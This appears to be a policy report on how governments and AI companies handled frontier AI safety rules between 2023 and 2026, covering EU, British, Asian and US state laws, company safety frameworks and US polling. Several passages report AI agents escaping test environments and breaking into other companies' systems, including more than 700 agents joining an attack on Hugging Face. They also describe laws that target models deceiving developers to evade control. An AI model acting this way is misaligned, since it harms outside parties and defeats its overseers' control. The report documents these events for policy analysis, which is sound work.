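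President Macron publicly defended the new position on 17 November, saying that the EU should "regulate the uses, rather than the technologies themselves", according to Manila Bulletin's *France's Macron warns against 'punitive' AI regulation* (2023). France, Germany and Italy then called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in a joint paper seen by Reuters, according to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). "Mandatory self-regulation" is close to a contradiction, and Kraus describes the proposal simply as voluntary. The governments' aim, as he quotes it, was to let European companies "emerge and carry our voice and values in the global race of AI".

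The most detailed account of the lobbying comes from Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels. Mistral was founded only in April 2023 and had 22 employees, but Cédric O, the former minister who lobbied for it, had easy access to Macron. As a minister in 2022, O had said "we need more regulation" and was willing to have different rules from the United States. A year later he helped organise an open letter from 150 companies claiming that the AI Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness. After a dinner at the Élysée, the founder of Dust, another French AI start-up, wrote that for the first time in his life he had said something one week and heard the head of state announce something based on it the next.

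In Germany, the start-up Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, some of them with Chancellor Olaf Scholz. The company argued in its lobbying papers that governments should regulate applications of AI but not the models. The German government adopted the same argument.

Lobbyists' access to officials doesn't prove that they influenced policy, and Corporate Europe Observatory is not a neutral source. Macron had been promoting start-ups since 2017 and might have reached the same view without lobbying. Still, France changed its position within months of getting a company that would have to comply with the rules. National industrial interest seems the best explanation, whether or not lobbying played a part.

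The three governments got only part of what they wanted. The December 2023 deal set transparency rules for developers of general-purpose models, and heavier duties only for models above a compute threshold. Corporate Europe Observatory thought that GPT-4 was the only model above the threshold at the time. Macron was still unhappy, and said that the EU could end up regulating "things that we no longer produce or invent", according to Brussels Signal's *EU’s AI regulation framework ‘not a good idea’, Macron says* (2023). But Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final act "perfectly manageable".

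In the autumn of 2023, President Biden was imposing the first federal reporting duty on frontier AI developers, while France was trying to block binding duties on the same kind of company. France therefore can't have been following the United States.

### What Brussels withdrew and what it postponed

The next push in Europe also came before the US election. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on European competitiveness requested by the Commission. Draghi thought Europe had largely missed the digital revolution and needed to invest at least €750 billion more each year. He counted about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and he named the AI Act among the rules that burdened European companies, especially small ones that can't afford large legal departments. The Commission made competitiveness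 the main theme of its new term.

Five months later, on 11 February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI liability directive, a 2022 proposal that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win damages. Vance attacked European regulation in Paris the same day, but his speech is unlikely to have prompted the withdrawal, which was part of an annual work programme that would have taken more than a day to write. The Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement on the directive, and Kraus notes that France had begun questioning it well before Trump's election.

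The United States nonetheless put pressure on other governments. Days after his inauguration, Trump called European fines on Apple, Google and Meta "a form of taxation". In February 2025 he signed an order threatening tariffs and other measures against countries whose digital taxes or rules hurt American companies, and his administration later lobbied against implementing the AI Act. Some Europeans also wanted a delay, including Sweden's prime minister, who called in the first half of 2025 for a pause in the act's rollout.

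The Commission proposed a delay on 19 November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the AI part of the package took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the duties for "high-risk" AI systems were due to apply. Stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and AI built into products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028.

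There was a good practical reason for the delay. The technical standards and guidance were late, and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules, as the law firm CMS (2026) explains. Companies can't easily comply with unfinished standards. But the Omnibus also made changes that had more to do with the competitiveness agenda than with missing standards. EU legislators weakened a duty on companies to make sure their staff understand AI, took machinery off the list of products subject to the full high-risk rules, and extended concessions for small businesses to somewhat larger ones.

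Hardly any of it concerned frontier AI. The high-risk rules govern how employers, schools and police forces use AI, and would apply even to a fairly simple program that sorts job applications. The EU left in place its duties on developers of general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. It also gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises those developers, power over more of their products, and banned the use of AI to make child abuse images or fake nude pictures of identifiable people. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies not to mistake the law for a broad pause.

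The legislators strengthened the AI Office, although the companies with the most to fear from it are American, and European employers and manufacturers got most of the relief. This suggests that the EU was not trying mainly to please Trump. Tariff threats may have made the Commission keener to show that it was cutting rules, but European businesses had been demanding cuts for years.

### Britain's promised bill

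Labour won the British election of July 2024 after promising binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. In that month's King's Speech, which set out its plans for new laws, the new government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". UKTN's *King's Speech* (2024) noted at the time that this was not yet a firm commitment to a bill.

On 13 January 2025, a week before Trump's inauguration, British Prime Minister Keir Starmer published a growth plan, the AI Opportunities Action Plan, and accepted its 50 recommendations. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped organise the Bletchley summit, wrote the plan. He recommended more computing power, special zones where data centres could get permission and electricity quickly, and much wider use of AI in public services. He also wanted ministers to keep supporting the AI Safety Institute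 while they pursued growth. Ministers moved quickly on the growth measures but not on the bill.

Washington's influence is easier to see in the delay to the UK's AI bill. In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had put the bill off partly to align themselves with the Trump administration. A government hoping for a trade deal had an obvious reason not to regulate American companies that spring. This doesn't explain the growth plan, because Clifford began work on it in the summer of 2024, and it is a weaker explanation for the later delays. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 again contained no AI bill (IAPP, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*, 2026).

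UK ministers sounded very different by the autumn of 2026, after AI agents broke into outside computer systems during tests. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said, "We will legislate wherever necessary", and told companies not to release systems whose risks they couldn't control. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that he had offered "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

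Within days the government did propose a new power, in a clause added late to a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill covers essential services such as energy and water. Under the new clause, an AI developer could count as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. Officials could then inspect the developer, test its systems or order it to test them, and penalise it for refusing, wherever in the world it was based. Smith (2026) complained in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that Parliament would have only one real chance to examine the clause.

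The complaint is fair, given how broad the power is. Smith also warned that regulation could deprive Britain of early access to the American and Chinese models it depends on. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11 percent in the EU. But Britain had no frontier AI law when the researchers counted, so something else must have caused the delayed and withheld releases there.

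At the end of November, 10 Downing Street was still promising to pass the cyber bill. Members of Parliament wanted much more. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in British safeguards. The government has no legal power to demand access to models, companies don't have to report incidents, and nobody has the power to stop a dangerous system. Lack of access had already caused trouble. The Trump administration had temporarily blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining new frontier models, and the British institute had only recently resumed its tests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. A British law could oblige a company to cooperate, but it would not help much if the American government forbade cooperation.

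As of early December 2026, Britain still has no frontier AI bill. The government wants an international agreement before it introduces dedicated legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to secure that agreement, which he calls the Manchester Compact, when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. He wants governments to agree that people must be able to step in when AI goes wrong, that developers must be open about risks, and that independent experts must be able to check developers' work.

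The argument for waiting is that Britain hosts few frontier companies and can't do much about the rest alone. But the United States also belongs to the G20, so if British legislation has to wait for an agreement, a government that dislikes AI regulation can delay it by refusing to agree. There are also divisions at home. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that the government was struggling to decide how far its rules should go and which risks they should address.

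### Canada, Japan, Australia, South Korea and India

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died unintentionally on 6 January 2025, two weeks before Trump took office, when Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament suspended. The bill, introduced in 2022, would have put duties on companies responsible for "high-impact" systems, and the government later proposed extending it to general-purpose models. It had been stuck in a parliamentary committee since 2023. After the bill died, the government chose to put less emphasis on regulation. In June 2025 Evan Solomon, Canada's first AI minister, said the country would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and concentrate on the economic benefits. Canada kept the AI safety institute it had set up in November 2024 and left "safety" in its name.

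Japan's parliament passed a law in May 2025 to promote AI research and use. It created a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and asked companies to cooperate with the government, but set no penalties for those that don't. In early 2024, a group in the governing party had drafted a much stricter proposal, which would have placed duties on developers of the most powerful models and fined those that failed to meet them. Japanese officials were mainly concerned that people and companies in Japan used AI less than those in other rich countries. They wanted Japan to be the easiest place in the world to develop and use AI, and that goal does not depend on who is president of the United States.

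In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten compulsory guardrails, including testing and human oversight, for high-risk uses of AI and for general-purpose models. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic reform, urged it to put the idea on hold. The government dropped the guardrails in December and decided to rely mostly on existing laws. A week earlier it had announced an AI safety institute with about A$30 million in funding, using the word "safety" after the British and American institutes had both dropped it from their names.

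South Korea put a binding duty on frontier developers a year after Trump had removed the American one. Its National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, during a constitutional crisis, and the act took effect in January 2026. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life. But the law is mild, with a maximum fine of 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year. Kraus quotes commentators who found it "far more innovation-friendly" than the EU's act.

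India had very little to retreat from. In March 2024 its technology ministry told large platforms to get permission before offering "under-tested" AI models to the public, then dropped the requirement two weeks later after start-ups protested. In guidelines published in November 2025, the government concluded that India didn't need a separate AI law for now, more or less the view it had held since 2023.

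### China's growing attention

Chinese leaders appear to have talked more about catastrophic risk while Western leaders talked less. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for an oversight system to ensure AI safety, in the decision that set economic policy for the next five years. That September a national standards committee published an AI safety governance framework. A revised version a year later gave more attention to loss of control and to the use of AI in making nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments similar to those Western companies had made. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China needed early-warning and emergency-response systems for AI, and in October the legislature added a provision on AI risk monitoring to the Cybersecurity Law.

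China's steps on AI safety are easy to overstate. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an official who uses it may mean preventing an AI from escaping human control, a data leak, or a chatbot from criticising the party. The rules that Chinese regulators enforce most strictly are about content. The framework and the company commitments are voluntary, and the State Council, China's cabinet, left a general AI law out of its 2025 plans after including one in 2023 and 2024. China was also investing heavily in AI and pressing businesses to adopt it. By the standards applied to Western governments, China had given frontier AI safety more attention and set up some institutions but made few binding rules, which put it roughly where the United States and Britain had been at the end of 2023.

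### The G7 in June 2025

G7 leaders met in Alberta in June 2025 and issued a statement on "AI for prosperity". The word "safety" never appears in the full text (G7, 2025), and "safe" appears once, in the title of an action plan from the year before. The leaders worried that AI would strain electricity grids and leave poorer countries behind, and they mentioned workers whose jobs might change. They did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

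Most of the statement is about getting governments and small businesses to use AI. The leaders still cited the Hiroshima process, which in 2023 had produced a code naming self-replicating models as a danger. The code had not changed, but the leaders now wanted to use the process's results to build "business and consumer confidence and trust", so that more companies would buy AI products.

Of the collective texts, this is the one Washington most plausibly influenced, because G7 statements need every member's agreement. Kraus suggests that leaders who wanted to calm relations with Trump may have hesitated to push AI policies he disliked. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* later advised Europeans to approach Washington about catastrophic risk, cybersecurity or children, and to avoid the label "AI safety".

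Trump may have had a veto over the word "safety", but he might not have needed it, because it isn't clear that anyone else in Alberta wanted a different text. France, Germany and Italy had opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in 2023. Japan had passed its promotion law three weeks earlier. Britain was delaying its bill, and Solomon had set out Canada's new priorities the week before.

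### How many governments followed Washington?

Counting France separately from the EU gives nine governments.

| Government | Main change | Timing | What best explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Opposed binding rules for general-purpose models | November 2023 | Domestic reasons |
| Canada | Bill lapsed; new minister put growth first | January and June 2025 | Domestic reasons |
| Japan | Promotion law without penalties | May 2025 | Domestic reasons |
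| Australia | Dropped compulsory guardrails | December 2025 | Domestic reasons |
| EU | Withdrew liability directive; delayed high-risk duties | February 2025 to July 2026 | Domestic reasons, with US pressure |
| UK | Delayed frontier AI bill | From early 2025 | Domestic reasons, with US pressure |
| South Korea | Created binding duties for the largest models | December 2024 | Did not retreat |
| India | Stayed with voluntary guidance | Since 2023 | Did not retreat, having promised little |
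| China | More official attention to frontier risk | From July 2024 | Did not retreat |

Four of the nine governments retreated for domestic reasons, two for a mixture of domestic reasons and American pressure, and three did not retreat. None clearly changed course only because Washington had, though Britain's bill is the closest case.

It is harder to rule out that the US retreat influenced other governments less directly. While Biden was president, a government that did nothing about frontier AI risked looking careless beside the United States. After January 2025 that risk was gone, and a minister who wanted to drop an unpopular AI bill could point to the country with the most AI companies and ask why anyone else should go first. Australia, Japan and Canada's new government made their decisions in those conditions. Trump probably made their choices easier, though each government also had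 its own reasons.

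## Which frontier AI safety measures survived?

By December 2026 the developers of the most powerful AI models had binding safety duties in the European Union, South Korea and California. New York and Illinois will add theirs from January 2027. All the US rules are state laws. The international scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley also survived, as did some voluntary company policies, though in weaker form.

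### The EU's duties for the largest models

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", which roughly means that they could cause large-scale damage across the EU. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. By July 2025, CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, counted GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models above the EU threshold. The European Commission is now reviewing that threshold, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*.

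A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. It can argue that the model is less capable than its size suggests, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that is unusually capable. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists what the developer must then do:

- test the model, including by attacking it
- assess and reduce systemic risks
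- report serious incidents
- protect the model and its hardware against theft and misuse

Releasing a model openly does not exempt the developer. Unlike Biden's reporting rule, these duties require companies to reduce the risks they find.

The act doesn't specify how much testing or protection is enough. For guidance, companies can turn to the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that follow its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

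A company first writes a framework that defines levels of risk, says what protections each level would require, and estimates when its models will reach the next one. Before releasing a model, it works out how each danger might come about, runs tests, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. If the risk is above the level it has called acceptable, it must add protections and reassess the model. The Commission's AI Office gets an unredacted copy of the framework. Companies must report serious incidents to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

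The code's weakness is that each company decides how much risk is acceptable. CSET thinks fixing the level in advance at least stops a company from lowering its standards just before a release. This helps, but a company that sets a low standard early can still comply fully with the code. Outsiders may not find out, because companies have to publish summaries only in limited circumstances.

### Who signed the code

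Euronews (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. The signatories listed in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, claiming that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai are not on the list either.

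Although its owner, Elon Musk, had campaigned against "woke AI", xAI signed the code's safety chapter, which covers weapons and loss of control. It did not sign the other chapters. It called other parts of the AI Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright rules an overreach, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025).

Companies may have signed the EU code of practice without liking its rules. Signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025), and the Trump administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta did not sign, but the AI Act still binds it, so it has to show that it complies in some other way.

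### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission promised signatories a lenient first year, and developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. But the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Only the AI Office can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explains, so companies can't look for a more lenient national regulator.

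*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the office can first demand documents, then examine a model, including its source code, and finally require changes. In an extreme case, it can have the model withdrawn from the European market. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, that would be more than €9 billion.

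So far the Commission has mostly requested information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. Some concerned safety, external testing and monitoring models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had escaped from test environments and broken into other companies' systems. It asked how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. In the best-known case, more than 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the companies had filed reports but that she still had no overall picture. She told journalists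 in Lisbon that Brussels had learned of some incidents from the press and that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)), so even a strict reporting deadline can't ensure that every incident is reported.

Lawyers disagree about whether the act covers these incidents, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. One difficulty may be that the act's duties apply to companies that put a model on the European market, while the break-ins happened during tests. The code asks companies to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but it is voluntary.

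Campaigners want the Commission to go further. In an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, three European organisations pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies say about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. That would take many more staff. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, one of the three, which recommended at least 160 to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

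### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to the state. California and New York both weakened their laws considerably before finalizing them.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 |
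| Main duties fall on | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Who can seek penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
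| Maximum in an earlier version | $10 million | $10 million, then $30 million |

California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident would contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would also have to do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

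A large developer must publish a framework for managing these risks and a report on each new model. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. This matters because a company may use its most capable model for months before releasing it. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

The law also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and the Attorney General can sue those that don't. But a $1 million penalty is only 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and a much smaller share for OpenAI or Google.

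According to an analysis by the California Legislature, besides cutting the penalty, legislators amended the bill to keep assessments of internal models out of public view, remove contractors from the whistleblower protections, and limit some kinds of reportable incident to those that do actual harm. Earlier proposals had also included outside audits and a "kill switch" for shutting a model down, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations*.

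The narrower definition of an incident could matter a great deal. Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury. It must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Under that wording, OpenAI may not have had to tell California about the attack on Hugging Face, which was the sort of event that people worried about loss of control want reported.

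New York's legislators had written a tougher bill than the one Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026. The final version borrows much of its text from California, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), and it cuts the penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the state kept the shorter reporting deadline and gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write further rules. The office could update the requirements without new legislation.

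Illinois brought back outside audits with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Large developers will have to hire an independent auditor every year, a requirement that neither of the other states has (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits do not start until January 2028. They will be useful for checking whether a company has complied, but a company could pass while following a framework that requires too little.

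Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, the sort of influence Trump complained about in his December 2025 order.

### What happened to the Seoul promises

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese company now called Z.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit and to define the point at which a risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that point.

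Most leading companies published frameworks. By September 2025 California's legislators were calling this an industry best practice, but they added that reporting was neither consistent nor sufficient, which was one of their reasons for making it compulsory. Companies did much worse on the harder promise. CSET, drawing on outside assessments from 2025, found that acceptable levels of risk were "almost universally undefined". Another review it cited found that fewer than half of the companies examined reported substantive testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism.

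Some companies also gave themselves more freedom to relax their safety requirements. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and promised to acknowledge any such change publicly.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it weakened its pledge to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. There is a serious argument for the change, because if a more careful company stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead. But no company has a significant lead in a close race, so the pledge would lapse when a company has the most to lose by pausing and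 the pressure to cut corners is greatest. The original pledge was also the nearest thing to the Seoul commitment not to develop a model whose risks a company couldn't control.

The frameworks have meanwhile gained legal force. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, outlines what the EU code requires a framework to cover, including safety margins, staffing and record keeping. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but can't stop the company from rewriting it, as long as the company publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A pledge to pause is therefore more binding than it was in 2024 while it stays in a company's framework, but the company can remove it just as easily as before.

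### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report gives governments a shared account of the science, and dozens of governments and international bodies have nominated experts to advise on it. The first full edition came out in January 2025, just before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, just before the New Delhi summit.

The report imposes no duties and makes no policy recommendations, which probably made it easier for governments to keep supporting it. But it has continued to present the risks of loss of control and biological weapons to officials whose own summit declarations had stopped mentioning them. The German Marshall Fund suggests that Europeans and Americans could still work together on safety through the report's writing group.

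The report and the binding rules also have experts and ideas in common. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the report, chaired one of the groups that wrote the EU code. Legislators in California justified SB 53 by pointing to risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions", two of the international report's risk categories. The similarity may only be in vocabulary, but the New Delhi declaration avoided these terms.

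### Why did these measures survive?

Early adoption helped a measure survive only if the measure was also hard to repeal. The EU's AI Act had been law for months when Trump returned to office, and weakening it would have required the agreement of the European Parliament and most member states. When they did amend it through the Digital Omnibus, they left the duties on general-purpose models in place. Biden's reporting duty was older than the AI Act but was revoked in a day. All three state laws date from the period when competitiveness had supposedly won out over safety, so measures could also survive without an early start.

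Asking for disclosure instead of a licence seems to have mattered more. None of the surviving measures requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, though the EU is a partial exception because the AI Office can have a model withdrawn after release. The Senate's licensing plans failed, and California dropped the kill switch requirement. Disclosure also appeals to both parties. Of nine state transparency bills that the German Marshall Fund counted, Democrats proposed four, Republicans proposed four, and one had sponsors from both. But Biden's rule did not survive, even though it required little more than disclosure.

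The fate of that rule is the best evidence for the third feature, a venue outside Washington. Biden's order and SB 53 used the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and both mainly required companies to report on their models and how they managed the risks. Trump could revoke the order on his own, but he couldn't revoke a state law, and Congress refused to do it for him. Governments outside Washington could keep a rule if they wanted one, but many didn't. Canada's bill lapsed, Australia dropped its guardrails, Britain is still waiting for legislation, and California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the stricter bill that came before SB 53.

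Acceptance by the leading companies is harder to judge because it often results from the law. OpenAI and Google signed the EU code when they already had to comply with the act behind it. California offers better evidence, because Anthropic supported SB 53 while it was still a bill. But the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that two trade groups opposed the bill and three others wanted changes first. Industry opposition didn't stop the bill from becoming law, though it may help explain the smaller penalties. Large companies could accept the remaining duties fairly easily because they had already promised most of them.

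Of the four factors, location most clearly separates the surviving measures from Biden's order, and disclosure best explains why states could pass these laws when Congress couldn't agree on a licence. But Congress could remove the protection that location gives. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would have replaced the frontier laws of all three states with federal rules. Preemption has become far less likely since the November elections, according to National Law Review. Even the FRONTIER Act would have made developers publish their safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside review. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and audits.

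## Did public concern about AI fall after 2023?

General concern about AI jumped in 2023 and has stayed near that level in the longest-running survey on the question. Fear that AI will wipe out humanity fell during 2024 but was almost back to its earlier level by spring 2026. American politicians who turned away from frontier AI safety in 2024 and 2025 were not following the voters. But hardly anyone ranked AI among the issues that mattered most to them, so a politician could drop the subject without much risk of losing votes.

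To find out whether opinion has changed, pollsters have to ask the same question in the same words at different times. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out that few have done this for AI.

### General concern about AI

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. McClain and Park (2026) report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. The rise came in ChatGPT's first year, and concern stayed high as people got used to chatbots.

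Other pollsters ask whether AI does more harm than good. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who think it does fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025, then rose by eight points by 2026. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also shows a sharp rise between 2025 and 2026 on a similar question, though its record is shorter.

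| Pollster | Answer counted | Results | Latest survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, from McClain and Park | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2021: 37%; 2022: 38%; 2023: 52%; 2024: 51%; 2025: 50%; 2026: 52% | 22–28 June 2026; 3,488 adults |
| Gallup and Bentley University | AI does more harm than good | 2023: 40%; 2025: 31%; 2026: 39% | 2026; US adults |
| Quinnipiac University | AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | April 2025: 44%; March 2026: 55% | 19–23 March 2026; 1,397 adults |

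Pew's total stayed steady because two large changes nearly cancelled out. The share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in 2026, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59 to 47 percent. Gallup also found growing concern among young people, 47 percent of whom now think AI does more harm than good, up from 30 percent in 2023. Older people are no longer reliably more wary of AI than younger people.

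Worry about jobs probably explains much of the public's concern about AI. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in 2026.

### Fear of human extinction

None of those questions mentions catastrophic risk. The best evidence on public concern about it comes from YouGov, which has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth. In April 2023, within weeks of the pause letter, 46 percent said they were very or somewhat concerned.

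The figure then drifted down to 43 percent that November, according to YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), and to 39 percent in YouGov's March 2024 survey. Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports the lowest result, 36 percent, from a YouGov survey at the end of 2024. The figure was still only 37 percent in March 2025, but YouGov (2025) found 43 percent three months later, and YouGov (2026) found 45 percent.

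| Dates of YouGov survey | Respondents | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% |
| 14–18 March 2024 | 1,073 adult citizens | 39% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 45% |

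A survey of about 1,100 people has a margin of error of roughly 4 points, so the margin on the difference between two such surveys is nearly 6 points (the square root of 4² + 4²). The ten-point fall between April 2023 and late 2024 and the nine-point rise since then both clearly exceed that margin, but the one-point gap between April 2023 and April 2026 does not. As far as anyone can tell from these surveys, Americans are as worried about extinction now as they were in April 2023, around the time the heads of the AI labs were signing statements about it.

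In February 2026 YouGov found 41 percent concerned about extinction, slightly fewer than the previous June. This is weak evidence that concern about AI fell, because the February question asked about "a technology" ending the human race and did not name AI.

### Why did some measures dip and not others?

In YouGov's surveys, concern about AI in general followed much the same pattern as concern about extinction. The share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society fell from 42 percent in March 2024 to 34 percent that December, then rose to 47 percent in June 2025 and was 46 percent in spring 2026. Pew's results fit the explanation that people stayed uneasy about AI in general and lost interest only in extinction, but Gallup's and YouGov's don't.

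The wording of the poll questions may explain more. Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement and lets them answer that they feel both equally. Someone who stopped worrying about extinction in 2024 but started worrying about deepfakes would have given Pew the same answer throughout. Gallup and YouGov ask people to judge what AI does or will do, and those judgements seem to have softened for a while as more people tried the products. The link to product use is a guess, but it fits Gallup's finding that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly improved for two years before slipping in 2026.

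YouGov first asked about extinction in April 2023, when the pause letter was in the news and concern may have been unusually high. Measuring from that month may therefore exaggerate the later fall.

### What does "concerned about extinction" mean?

Critics suspected that YouGov's first survey had prompted people to think of extinction. Before asking about it, YouGov had asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence and had quoted the pause letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". So within days YouGov ran a second survey that asked about extinction before asking about the pause, let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible, and listed AI with eight other threats. The result was again 46 percent.

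That is good evidence that the order of the questions made little difference. But the second survey also gives reasons not to take the number too literally:

- Before naming any causes, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the human race ending at all. Only 43 percent were, fewer than were concerned about AI ending it, although the general danger includes the specific one. Naming a cause apparently makes people more worried about it.
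- AI came fifth of the nine threats, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change.
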